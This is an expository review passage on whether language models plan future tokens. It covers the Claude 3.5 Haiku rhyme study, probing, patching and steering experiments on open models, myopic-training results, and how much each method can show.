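# Do language models plan ahead? Evidence from before and alongside Anthropic's rhyme study

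## What counts as planning ahead, and what the rhyme study claimed

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Planning ahead would mean choosing a later word first, then choosing the words before it to lead there. Researchers have looked for evidence of this since at least 2023. They have decoded later words from the numbers inside a model, altered the part of training that might make a model prepare for later words, and found look-ahead in a network that plays chess. The best-known result came in March 2025, when the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word before writing the line that ends in it. How much that result shows depends on how these models work and what counts as planning.

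### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token's position in the text, it holds a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum at each position that position's residual stream.

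Two kinds of component write into these streams. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the vector at each position separately. Attention heads copy information between positions, but only forwards, so a head working at the tenth token can read the streams of tokens one to ten but no later ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens each stream to an addressable memory that the heads write to and read from. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

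The hidden states of earlier positions stay readable throughout. Whatever the model computes at a line break is open to every token of the next line, so the architecture leaves room for planning. It is the training that seems to give no reason for it. Developers train a model on existing text, and the quantity they minimise is a sum of separate errors,

$$\ell = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n,$$

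where $\ell_i$ measures how badly the model predicted token $i+1$ from the tokens up to $i$. No term scores a sentence as a whole. Since each term depends only on how well the model does at its immediate task, it is not obvious how any preparation for the future arises, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, point out. The training text also supplies the next token whatever the model predicted. A model that should have written "an" and predicted "a" gets the "an" anyway and carries on from there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, take up a suggestion by Bachmann and Nagarajan that this weakens the pressure to plan, because the model never has to continue from its own bad choices.

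The argument has two weaknesses. First, position 12 reads the hidden states at position 5, so the error at position 12 depends partly on what the model computed at position 5, and ordinary training adjusts that earlier computation too. This could produce what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, in which the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but helps with later ones. Their rival explanation, breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. Second, people wrote the training text, and people plan. If a poet chose "rabbit" early and wrote the line towards it, a good guess at "rabbit" makes the words before it easier to predict, so some anticipation can improve next-token prediction itself.

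### The rhyme experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons tend to serve many unrelated functions, so the team trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million units called features. Few features are active at any moment, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a rhyme sound. For a given prompt, the team drew a graph of which features activated which others on the way to the output. The graph describes the substitute, so the team used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by intervening in the original model.

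The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised this by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. The team expected to find one path that made the final word make sense and a parallel path that made it rhyme.

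The graph instead showed features for the rhyme sound active on the token "it". These fed into features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the line-break token, before the second line had begun. These candidate features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promoted the output "rabbit".

The interventions supported this. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When it suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The team repeated this last intervention at each token, and it affected the final word only at the line break.

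The rhyme study also examined a word in the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the transition to one that suited "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the more interesting half of the finding because storing a rhyme for the end of the line would not by itself explain why the model dropped the comparison.

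To see whether the effect held beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, though one of the lines printed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". After a first line about the silver moon and its gentle light, inserting "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which plainly prepares for its last word. In a verse about a bot named Claude, it gave "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line prepares for "green". The 70% counts only final words. The evidence that the model also writes towards the word comes from the graph for "like" and from rewritten lines such as these.

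Lindsey and colleagues limit their own claim. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, either because their substitute model lacked the right features or because Claude does not always plan. Across all the behaviours they studied, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their cases a biased sample and "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in some cases but not how often. Maar and colleagues, who later tested 23 open models, add that the evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

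Anthropic has since repeated the carrot couplet test on a larger model with a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a hidden state of Claude Opus 4.6 in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. The description of the state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's state at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. This makes it less likely that the original result was an artefact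 of one tool or one model. However, this model is also closed, and the test covers only one couplet.

### Three questions and two definitions

Claims about planning conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a hidden state contains information about later tokens, whether the model computed that information to help predict those tokens, and whether the information changes the tokens written before them.

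For the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that candidate rhymes are present in the model at the line break. They also found, on a handful of examples, that these candidates influence the words before the rhyme. They did not test why the model computes the candidates at that point. The next token is "His", and "rabbit" doesn't seem to help predict it, but this only hints that the model is preparing for later words. Testing that would require changing how a model is trained.

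In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) similarly distinguishes content about the future, the computation that produces it, and its causal effect on a choice, and holds that evidence for one does not by itself establish the next. The second category, computation, concerns how a model builds or organises a representation of the future, not whether training produced that representation because it helps with later tokens.

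Two groups have turned the rhyme study into definitions, both in two parts. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating, at an earlier position, a representation that encodes properties of a later goal token, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful when the representation helps cause the goal token and the tokens in between make it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen build causation in from the start. Given an input of $n$ tokens, the model must hold a representation that

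1. causes it to output a particular token or concept $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k>1$ (forward planning), and
2. causes it to output a context that licenses $t$ (backward planning).

The stricter wording excludes cases in which the future is merely predictable. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a decoder may well be able to read off later numbers, yet the task needs no plan. The wording also excludes cases in which a representation causes a later token without influencing the words that lead to it. Suppose that a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and that removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin" later. The next word, "is", doesn't depend on knowing the capital, so the representation doesn't help shape the words leading to "Austin".

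For comparison, a model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an", and the right choice depends on a word it has not yet written. In Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were active at "is" and fed features promoting "an". Here the later word influences the earlier one, and both conditions can hold.

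Two simpler explanations might account for this example without planning. The "accountant" feature might make "an" more likely directly, because their vectors happen to be similar. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so a good part of it must run through intermediate steps. The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen answer that the same kind of mechanism appears when a model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", and the model is unlikely to treat "is 1" as one word. The example is still limited because the plan reaches over only one token, while the rhyme plan has to span a line, and I find no comparable way to dismiss that limit.

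The example also shows that planning differs from pre-caching. Representing "accountant" is immediately useful because it determines the next token, so a model trained with no incentive to prepare for later tokens could still learn to do it. A model could also store information only for later use, without it affecting the words in between.

### What the four methods can show

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property out of a language model's hidden states. If it succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain the information, but the language model may not use it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, note that attention heads may simply copy the rhyme from the end of the line to the line break, where nothing later reads it. They therefore distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", which a probe can detect, from a "causally active planning site",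 and found models that have only the representation at the line break. A probe may also learn to work out the answer itself rather than read it from the hidden states. Nor does a probe's failure show that the information is absent. Sion's probe for paths that a model had not chosen scored 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline given only the text and the choice, but he declined to conclude that the model did not represent those paths.

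Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state with the state from a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again with one hidden state taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that state carried enough information to redirect the model in this context. If nothing changes, the information that matters is elsewhere. Patching can test whether the model uses the information, which a probe cannot, but it doesn't show why training put the information there. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can also change with the choice of metric and altered input.

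Ablation sets a component to zero. If the output gets worse, the component was probably contributing to it. When Hanna and Ameisen ablated the planning features, the models did worse on sentences that call for "an" and hardly changed on those that call for "a", the more common article and so the default. But zero may be a value the component never takes in normal use, in which case the damage results from an abnormal state and is weak evidence of what the component does. Ablating randomly chosen features occasionally did harm too, so any ablation experiment should include this comparison. If the output doesn't get worse, another component may hold the same information.

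Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden state to change its output. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) altered the part of a hidden state that predicts whether the upcoming word starts with a vowel sound. At the most responsive layers, this flipped 84–90% of the choices between "a" and "an". A result like this shows that the model responds to the vector, but not that it forms the same state without steering.

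Maar and colleagues infer more from steering. They reason that if a position held no plan for a later token, intervening there could not change that token in a predictable way. That seems too strong. Steering at the last word of a poem's first line may only make the model represent "grab it" as some other ending. The model could then look up that ending when a rhyme is due, without having planned the rhyme. The "green" experiment has a related weakness, because the experimenters supplied the plan. The suppression of "rabbit" is stronger evidence of planning, because the experimenters removed something the model had produced by itself, and the line changed to fit another ending.

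## Reading upcoming words from hidden states, and testing whether the model uses them

More than a year before the rhyme study, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a model's upcoming text they could read from a single hidden state. Their paper, *Future Lens*, used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to help produce "New", and they tested whether it also contains information about "York" and "City".

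### Decoding several tokens from one state

Pal and colleagues compared four methods. Two are linear probes, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights. One probe maps the state at "in" directly to a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The other estimates the final-layer state one position later, from which GPT-J would predict "York", and uses GPT-J's own output step to turn the estimate into a token. They trained separate probes for each layer and each distance, up to four tokens ahead, on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, GPT-J's training data, and tested them on another 1,000.

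The other two methods are forms of activation patching. The experimenter runs GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaces the hidden state of its last token with the state from "in" at the same layer. The remaining layers then run as usual. Nothing in the unrelated prompt suggests New York, so if GPT-J writes "New York City", the transplanted state must have contained some of the information needed to produce those words.

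A failure would be weaker evidence than a success, since the prompt might be bad at drawing the information out. Pal and colleagues therefore also learned a prompt for each layer, made of ten vectors in place of words. They adjusted the vectors to bring GPT-J's predictions after the transplant as close as possible to its predictions in the original text, while leaving GPT-J itself unchanged.

The learned prompt worked best. At the best layers it recovered GPT-J's own choice for the token after next ("York") with more than 48% accuracy. A bigram baseline, which uses only counts of neighbouring tokens in 900,000 documents, reached 20.1%. Accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer, but accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers. Perhaps the last layers lose information about later tokens as they finalize the prediction of the next one.

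Accuracy also depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence. It was 26% where confidence was below 30%, and 95% where confidence was above 90%. The method does not seem to find only memorised names like "New York City", because accuracy on names of several tokens was similar to or slightly lower than on other text, at 44%, 42% and 37% for two, three and four tokens ahead.

### How much of the score comes from the state

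The 48% looks stronger than it is, partly because Pal and colleagues sampled only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Text is probably more predictable there, and the confidence figures suggest this matters a good deal.

The other choice concerns what the model sees during the test. Before asking for "York", the transplant methods add "New" to the prompt, and before asking for "City" they add "New York". The prediction $n$ tokens after the next one is

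$$\hat{y}_{M+n} = G\big([c_1,\dots,c_M,\,x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+n}]\;\|\;h_M^l := h_T^l\big),$$

where $G$ is GPT-J, $c_1$ to $c_M$ are the prompt, $x_{T+1}$ to $x_{T+n}$ are the tokens GPT-J generated in the original context, and the last term is the transplant at layer $l$. GPT-J hardly needs to know about Madison Square Garden to guess that "York" follows "New". The 48% therefore measures what the state and the preceding token provide together.

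The bigram baseline doesn't separate the two, because GPT-J can predict more from a token than bigram counts can. A better control would keep the learned prompt and the preceding token but transplant a hidden state from unrelated text. The linear probes test the original question more directly, since they receive only the hidden state. Averaging the published results for short and long tokens gives about 25% for both probes at layer 14, only five points above the baseline. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so this figure is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what the hidden state contains about upcoming words.

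A successful transplant also does not settle what the state contains. At layer 14, the state still has half the network to pass through, so it might contain only "Madison Square Garden", and later layers might retrieve the city. In that case, GPT-J would not yet have chosen "York".

Jenner and colleagues, who found look-ahead in a chess network in 2024, object that Pal and colleagues do not ask whether information about future tokens affects the current token. Even if "York" could be decoded perfectly from the state at "in", the model might not use that information to choose "New".

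The information also doesn't reach far ahead in ordinary text. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on three newer models using passages from the Pile, and accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from token frequency.

How far ahead the hidden states carry information seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes from before the output reveal about those from later in it. They compared an artificial grammar, path-finding problems and natural text. The earlier states kept information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required a longer horizon, but the information was concentrated near the next token when only local syntax mattered. This method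 avoids the problem of a probe that computes the answer itself, but it cannot show that the model uses the information it stores.

Later work decodes units larger than words. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov et al., 2025) looked for the upcoming paragraph in the hidden states just before it, and *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025) trained probes to predict attributes of a whole response from the prompt.

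Hanna and Ameisen checked one such result by intervening. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe on the hidden states at the prompt's last token could predict which of four common animals Llama-3 8B would choose, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced that token's states in every layer with states from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the animal changed to match the other prompt in fewer than 10% of cases, and mostly it did not change at all. Apparently the rest of the prompt, which was left in place, was enough to determine the animal. The model might also spread its choice over several positions, which this experiment would not detect.

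### Rhymes that a probe finds but the model does not use

Ma and Rui made a similar comparison in couplets at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had appeared to plan. They had Claude write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had open models write new ones. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the model's hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word appeared. These probes did far better than the probes for ordinary text did at eight tokens. They also did better than probes inside the second line, even though those were closer to the rhyme word.

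The advantage of the line break over the first token of the second line tended to grow with model size in Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3, the three families tested. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Taken alone, this evidence would suggest that large models generally store a rhyme at the line break and write towards it.

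Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". One successful line was "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the success rates for replacing the states in all layers at one position.

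| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B responded clearly at the line break. In the other 13, the rhyme could often be read from the hidden states there, but the second line depended on the last word of the first line.

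When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, patching the last word had an effect up to about layer 30. After that, patching the line break had an effect instead, peaking at 63% at layer 33. They traced the transfer from the word to the line break to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only the route through these heads recovered 57%, while patching through randomly chosen heads recovered nothing.

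The patching used only five pairs of lines, and the 63% has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. That uncertainty doesn't matter much, because the contrast with the other models is so large. Steering, which used far more data, gave the same pattern. It succeeded 85–95% of the time at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and had no effect above noise in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

Ma and Rui's conclusion that Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break may be too strong. Maar and colleagues found that the same model still rhymed well when they stopped later tokens from attending to either the line break or the last word of the first line. It failed to rhyme when they blocked both. The line break seems to hold a second copy of the rhyme, which the model can use when the last word is blocked but doesn't otherwise need.

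### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models as small as one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning increases with model size in Qwen-3, but that even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom plans several tokens ahead. The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because they used different interventions and measured different things.

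Maar and colleagues computed the average hidden state for first lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted it from the average for another, and added the difference to the hidden state at a single token. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

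Maar and colleagues agree with Ma and Rui about where interventions work, but not about what an effect at the last word means. Maar and colleagues take it as a sign that the model represents its planned rhyme there, while Ma and Rui think it shows that the model keeps referring back to the word it has to rhyme with. Ma and Rui's reading assumes less, because steering there may only change the sound that the model retrieves when a rhyme is due.

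Evidence from small models is also a reason for caution. Jacopin (2026) initially reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that Anthropic's planning site, the line break, replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. But the intervention had worked at the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin reports that further experiments found the line break had no causal effect in either model.

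The case for planning in small models therefore rests on the words between the line break and the rhyme. To test these words, Maar and colleagues took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to finish what remained. If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to the rhyme, it should return to the same rhyme sound more often than chance, and all the models did.

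For unsteered lines, this might reflect the topic. A first line that ends in "night" can prompt a second line about darkness, which could easily end in "light" without any plan. The steered lines are better evidence, because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. They led back to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led back to their own. But a vector averaged from lines about nights and lights could carry some of their meaning as well as their sound.

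Hanna and Ameisen instead suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The larger Qwen-3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is respectable given that they normally rhyme only about 60% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered second line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it filled each gap. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the changed words had not made that rhyme more likely.

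The two tests can give different results for the same line. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so any hint of the rhyme must come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue steering, which already supplies the rhyme and leaves less for the hints to add. A weak hint could therefore show up in the regeneration test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them, so they may have changed only part of the plan.

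One weakness of regeneration is that it removes only the last word, so a model could pass by starting a suitable phrase two or three words before the end. Both groups' findings about the models' internals suggest that this often happens. In Qwen-3, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active partway through the second line and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features early, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that account for most of the steering effect. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly affect the output near the end of the second line.

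Hanna and Ameisen also occasionally found features for a specific word that were active before the model wrote it, such as a "night" feature active before "in the night". When they boosted such features in story fragments, Qwen-3 14B sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word, but only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

These open models also seem to carry forward mainly a rhyme sound, whereas Anthropic found features for particular words. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the rhyme from "light" to "night" or back, the probability of the chosen word shifted by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Steering between rhyme sounds had a larger effect. A sound alone would probably not lead the model to write a comparison, as "rabbit" did in the carrot couplet. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning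 for specific words may need larger models, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

### Shorter plans and stricter tests

The evidence for planning is better over a single token, and here the two groups' results are compatible. When Maar and colleagues steered models at the end of a question towards a different answer, for instance from "an eye" to "a heart", the choice between "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen found that without steering, Qwen-3 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Yet boosting the features for the upcoming noun helped models that usually failed. Models with four and eight billion parameters had far fewer of these features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. Small models can therefore follow a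 plan supplied by steering but often don't form one themselves. This would explain why Maar and colleagues found planning almost everywhere, while Hanna and Ameisen found that it grows with scale.

The effect extends beyond English articles to Chinese measure words. These go between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "three loaves of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen swapped the features for upcoming nouns between ten Chinese sentences. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. In Spanish, where "el" and "la" depend on the noun's gender, they found few planning features, and their interventions had little effect.

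Maar and colleagues added a control in a slightly longer task. Asked how many keys are left when there were seven and four were lost, Gemma3 27B answers "Now there are 3". Steering towards an answer of one made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. To test whether the steering had changed the number only by changing the verb, they put "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". In this example, at least, the steering vector must have carried some information about the number itself.

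Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a stricter standard. They count a feature as planning only if it promotes a later token and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. Given the first line of the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the standard. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the final step, so Gemma seems to have improvised its rhyme on a prompt where Claude had planned one.

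The same model did meet the standard on some programming problems. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the index "1" late in the line. A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and "1" never appeared. This is suggestive, but closing the bracket also removes the place where "1" would have gone. A feature that merely favoured the comma could pass the suppression test in the same way, so the only remaining evidence of a plan is that the feature promotes "1".

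## Training models that have no incentive to prepare for later words

Probing, patching and steering study models that are already trained, so they cannot show why training put information about later words in them. Wu and colleagues changed the training to test whether a model prepares this information for later tokens (pre-caching) or produces it as a by-product of predicting the next token (breadcrumbs). If models rely on pre-caching, one trained with no incentive to prepare should predict text noticeably worse.

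### How a later error changes an earlier computation

A transformer applies the same weights, $\theta$, at every position. To separate their effects, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. The error at position $j$ depends on $\theta_j$, but also on the copies at all earlier positions, because attention heads at $j$ read the hidden states there. Training adjusts the shared weights according to the gradient of the total error, which is a sum over pairs of positions:

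$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The error at a position adjusts the computation at that same position through the terms with $j=i$, and at earlier positions through the terms with $j>i$. If the carrot couplet were in the training text, a poor prediction of "rabbit" would change what the model computes both at the line break and just before the word.

Myopic training removes the terms with $j>i$. The model still reads the hidden states of earlier positions, but training treats them as fixed inputs. The model can learn to make better use of what earlier positions computed, but errors at later positions provide no training signal for changing those earlier computations.

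Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta),$$

where the last argument is the copy at the current position. In words, if all earlier positions use $\tilde\theta$, no other weights at the current position would predict the next token better. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best model without this restriction. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to myopic weights under certain conditions, including a strongly convex loss. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so in practice the gap is an estimate from two training runs.

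A small gap could still hide a lot of preparation. A model might sacrifice accuracy on the current token and win back about the same amount later. Wu and colleagues therefore also define the local myopia bonus, which measures the sacrifice. It keeps a normally trained model's weights $\theta^*$ at earlier positions and finds how much the best replacement at the current position would reduce the error:

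$$\hat c(\theta^*)=\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\big].$$

A large bonus would mean that the normal model gives up a good deal of accuracy now to prepare for later.

### Tasks that reward preparation

To check that the method detects pre-caching where it ought to exist, Wu and colleagues built a task around it. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

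$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

When the switch is off, the model only copies its input. When it is on, the model has to add up the sines of the ten previous inputs. The sine of the current input is never part of the current answer, so computing it early helps only with later answers.

The models had two layers. If the first layer prepares by computing one sine at each position, the second can add up ten of them. Otherwise, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute all their sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

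At $p=0.3$, the normally trained model reached a loss of 0.0030 and the myopic model reached 1.03. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. At $p=0.01$, about 90% of the sines are never needed, because the switch stays off for all of the next ten positions with probability $0.99^{10}$. The normal model still learned to prepare them, reaching a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

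Linear probes could also recover $\sin(10x_n)$ from the normal model's hidden state at position $n$ after the first layer. Here the probes could not have computed $\sin(10x_n)$ from $x_n$ themselves, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the normal model got 99% exactly right and the myopic model 26%. They also tested numbers of up to five digits padded with zeros. When the padded length grew from five to ten digits, the myopic model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, while the normal model's rose to 99%. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, so the normal model can apparently use those positions to work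 on the product. Myopic training gives no incentive to do this, and the longer input may also make the relevant digits harder for the myopic model to find.

A model that can prepare for later words won't necessarily do so. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and write the answer one digit at a time. When the digits ran from units to hundreds, the model could work out each digit when it was due. A probe at the equals sign could read the first digit of the answer, but its accuracy on the other two was near chance. In the usual order, the first digit depends on whether the later ones produce a carry. With this order, and chance at about 10%, the probe read the second digit with 29% accuracy, rising to 69% in models that received each number in the question as a single token.

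Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, since the models represented later digits mainly when the current digit required them. That seems right, but their explanation for the first case, that training doesn't reward representing later digits early, overlooks the terms with $j>i$. Those terms do reward preparation, though the reward is probably small when the model can do the same work just as well later. The model did prepare in the sine task, where it could not catch up later.

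### How much ordinary text rewards it

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, each cut to 64 tokens. They compared four versions:

| Version | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic, reading earlier hidden states from the finished normal model | 3.26 |
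| No context, predicting from the current token alone | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the probability the myopic model gives the correct token is about 11% lower on (geometric) average. Context reduces the loss by 2.05, from 5.33 to 3.28, and the myopic model keeps about 94% of that benefit even though no position has learned to compute anything specifically for later ones. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so any preparation for later tokens doesn't seem to make the normal model much worse at predicting the current one. The true bonus could be somewhat larger, because training may not have found the best replacement weights.

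Some of the 0.12 difference could arise because myopic training is a worse way to train a network, for reasons unrelated to preparation. But when Wu and colleagues broke the loss down by position on text from books, the myopic model did better than the normal one at the start of a passage and then fell behind. Pre-caching would produce this pattern, because the start of a passage has little earlier computation to draw on and the myopic model can use all of its computation to predict the next token. A model that had trained badly would probably do worse from the beginning.

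Wu and colleagues then tested the effect of scale, using models from the open Pythia family with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap widened with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do with ordinary text, but that pre-caching matters more in larger ones.

I put less weight on this trend than on the GPT-2 result. There was too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished Pythia models with either normal or myopic training. The myopic versions started with whatever preparation normal training had taught them, and if they kept some of it, the measured gap is too small. But the myopic versions also had to adapt to a new objective on limited data, while the normal versions continued with the old one, which could make the gap too large. Either bias might vary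 with model size. The sequences were again 64 tokens long, which is enough for a couplet but too short to show preparation over several paragraphs.

No one seems to have published a myopia gap for a model larger than 2.8 billion parameters. The closest later evidence is in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, for which Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on sequences of 4,096 tokens. They added an extra position after each token to make the prediction, which left the token's own position free to store information for later. Later positions could read only the most recent of these extra positions. This design reduced the loss by 0.042 in the smallest model, with 53 million parameters, and by 0.068 in the largest.

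The extra positions also give the model more computation, which could explain the growth that appears to support the Pythia trend. Monea and colleagues ran a control with the same extra positions in which one position still had to do both jobs. The advantage over this control was about 0.02 at every model size. Against a second control, which let later positions read all the extra ones, the advantage was 0.008 in the smallest model and roughly 0.02 in the others. Combining the two jobs therefore seems to hurt performance, but there is little sign that the effect keeps growing with scale. This effect also differs from the myopia gap, because all of these models could learn to prepare for later words.

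### Tracing individual features to their source

The myopia gap is one number for a whole model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, instead traced why a model develops a particular feature, by which they mean a direction in its hidden states. For a hidden state at one position and layer, they split the training gradient into three parts:

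- the direct part, which runs through that hidden state to the prediction of the next token;
- the pre-cached part, which runs through it to predictions at later positions;
- the shared part, which does not run through it at all.

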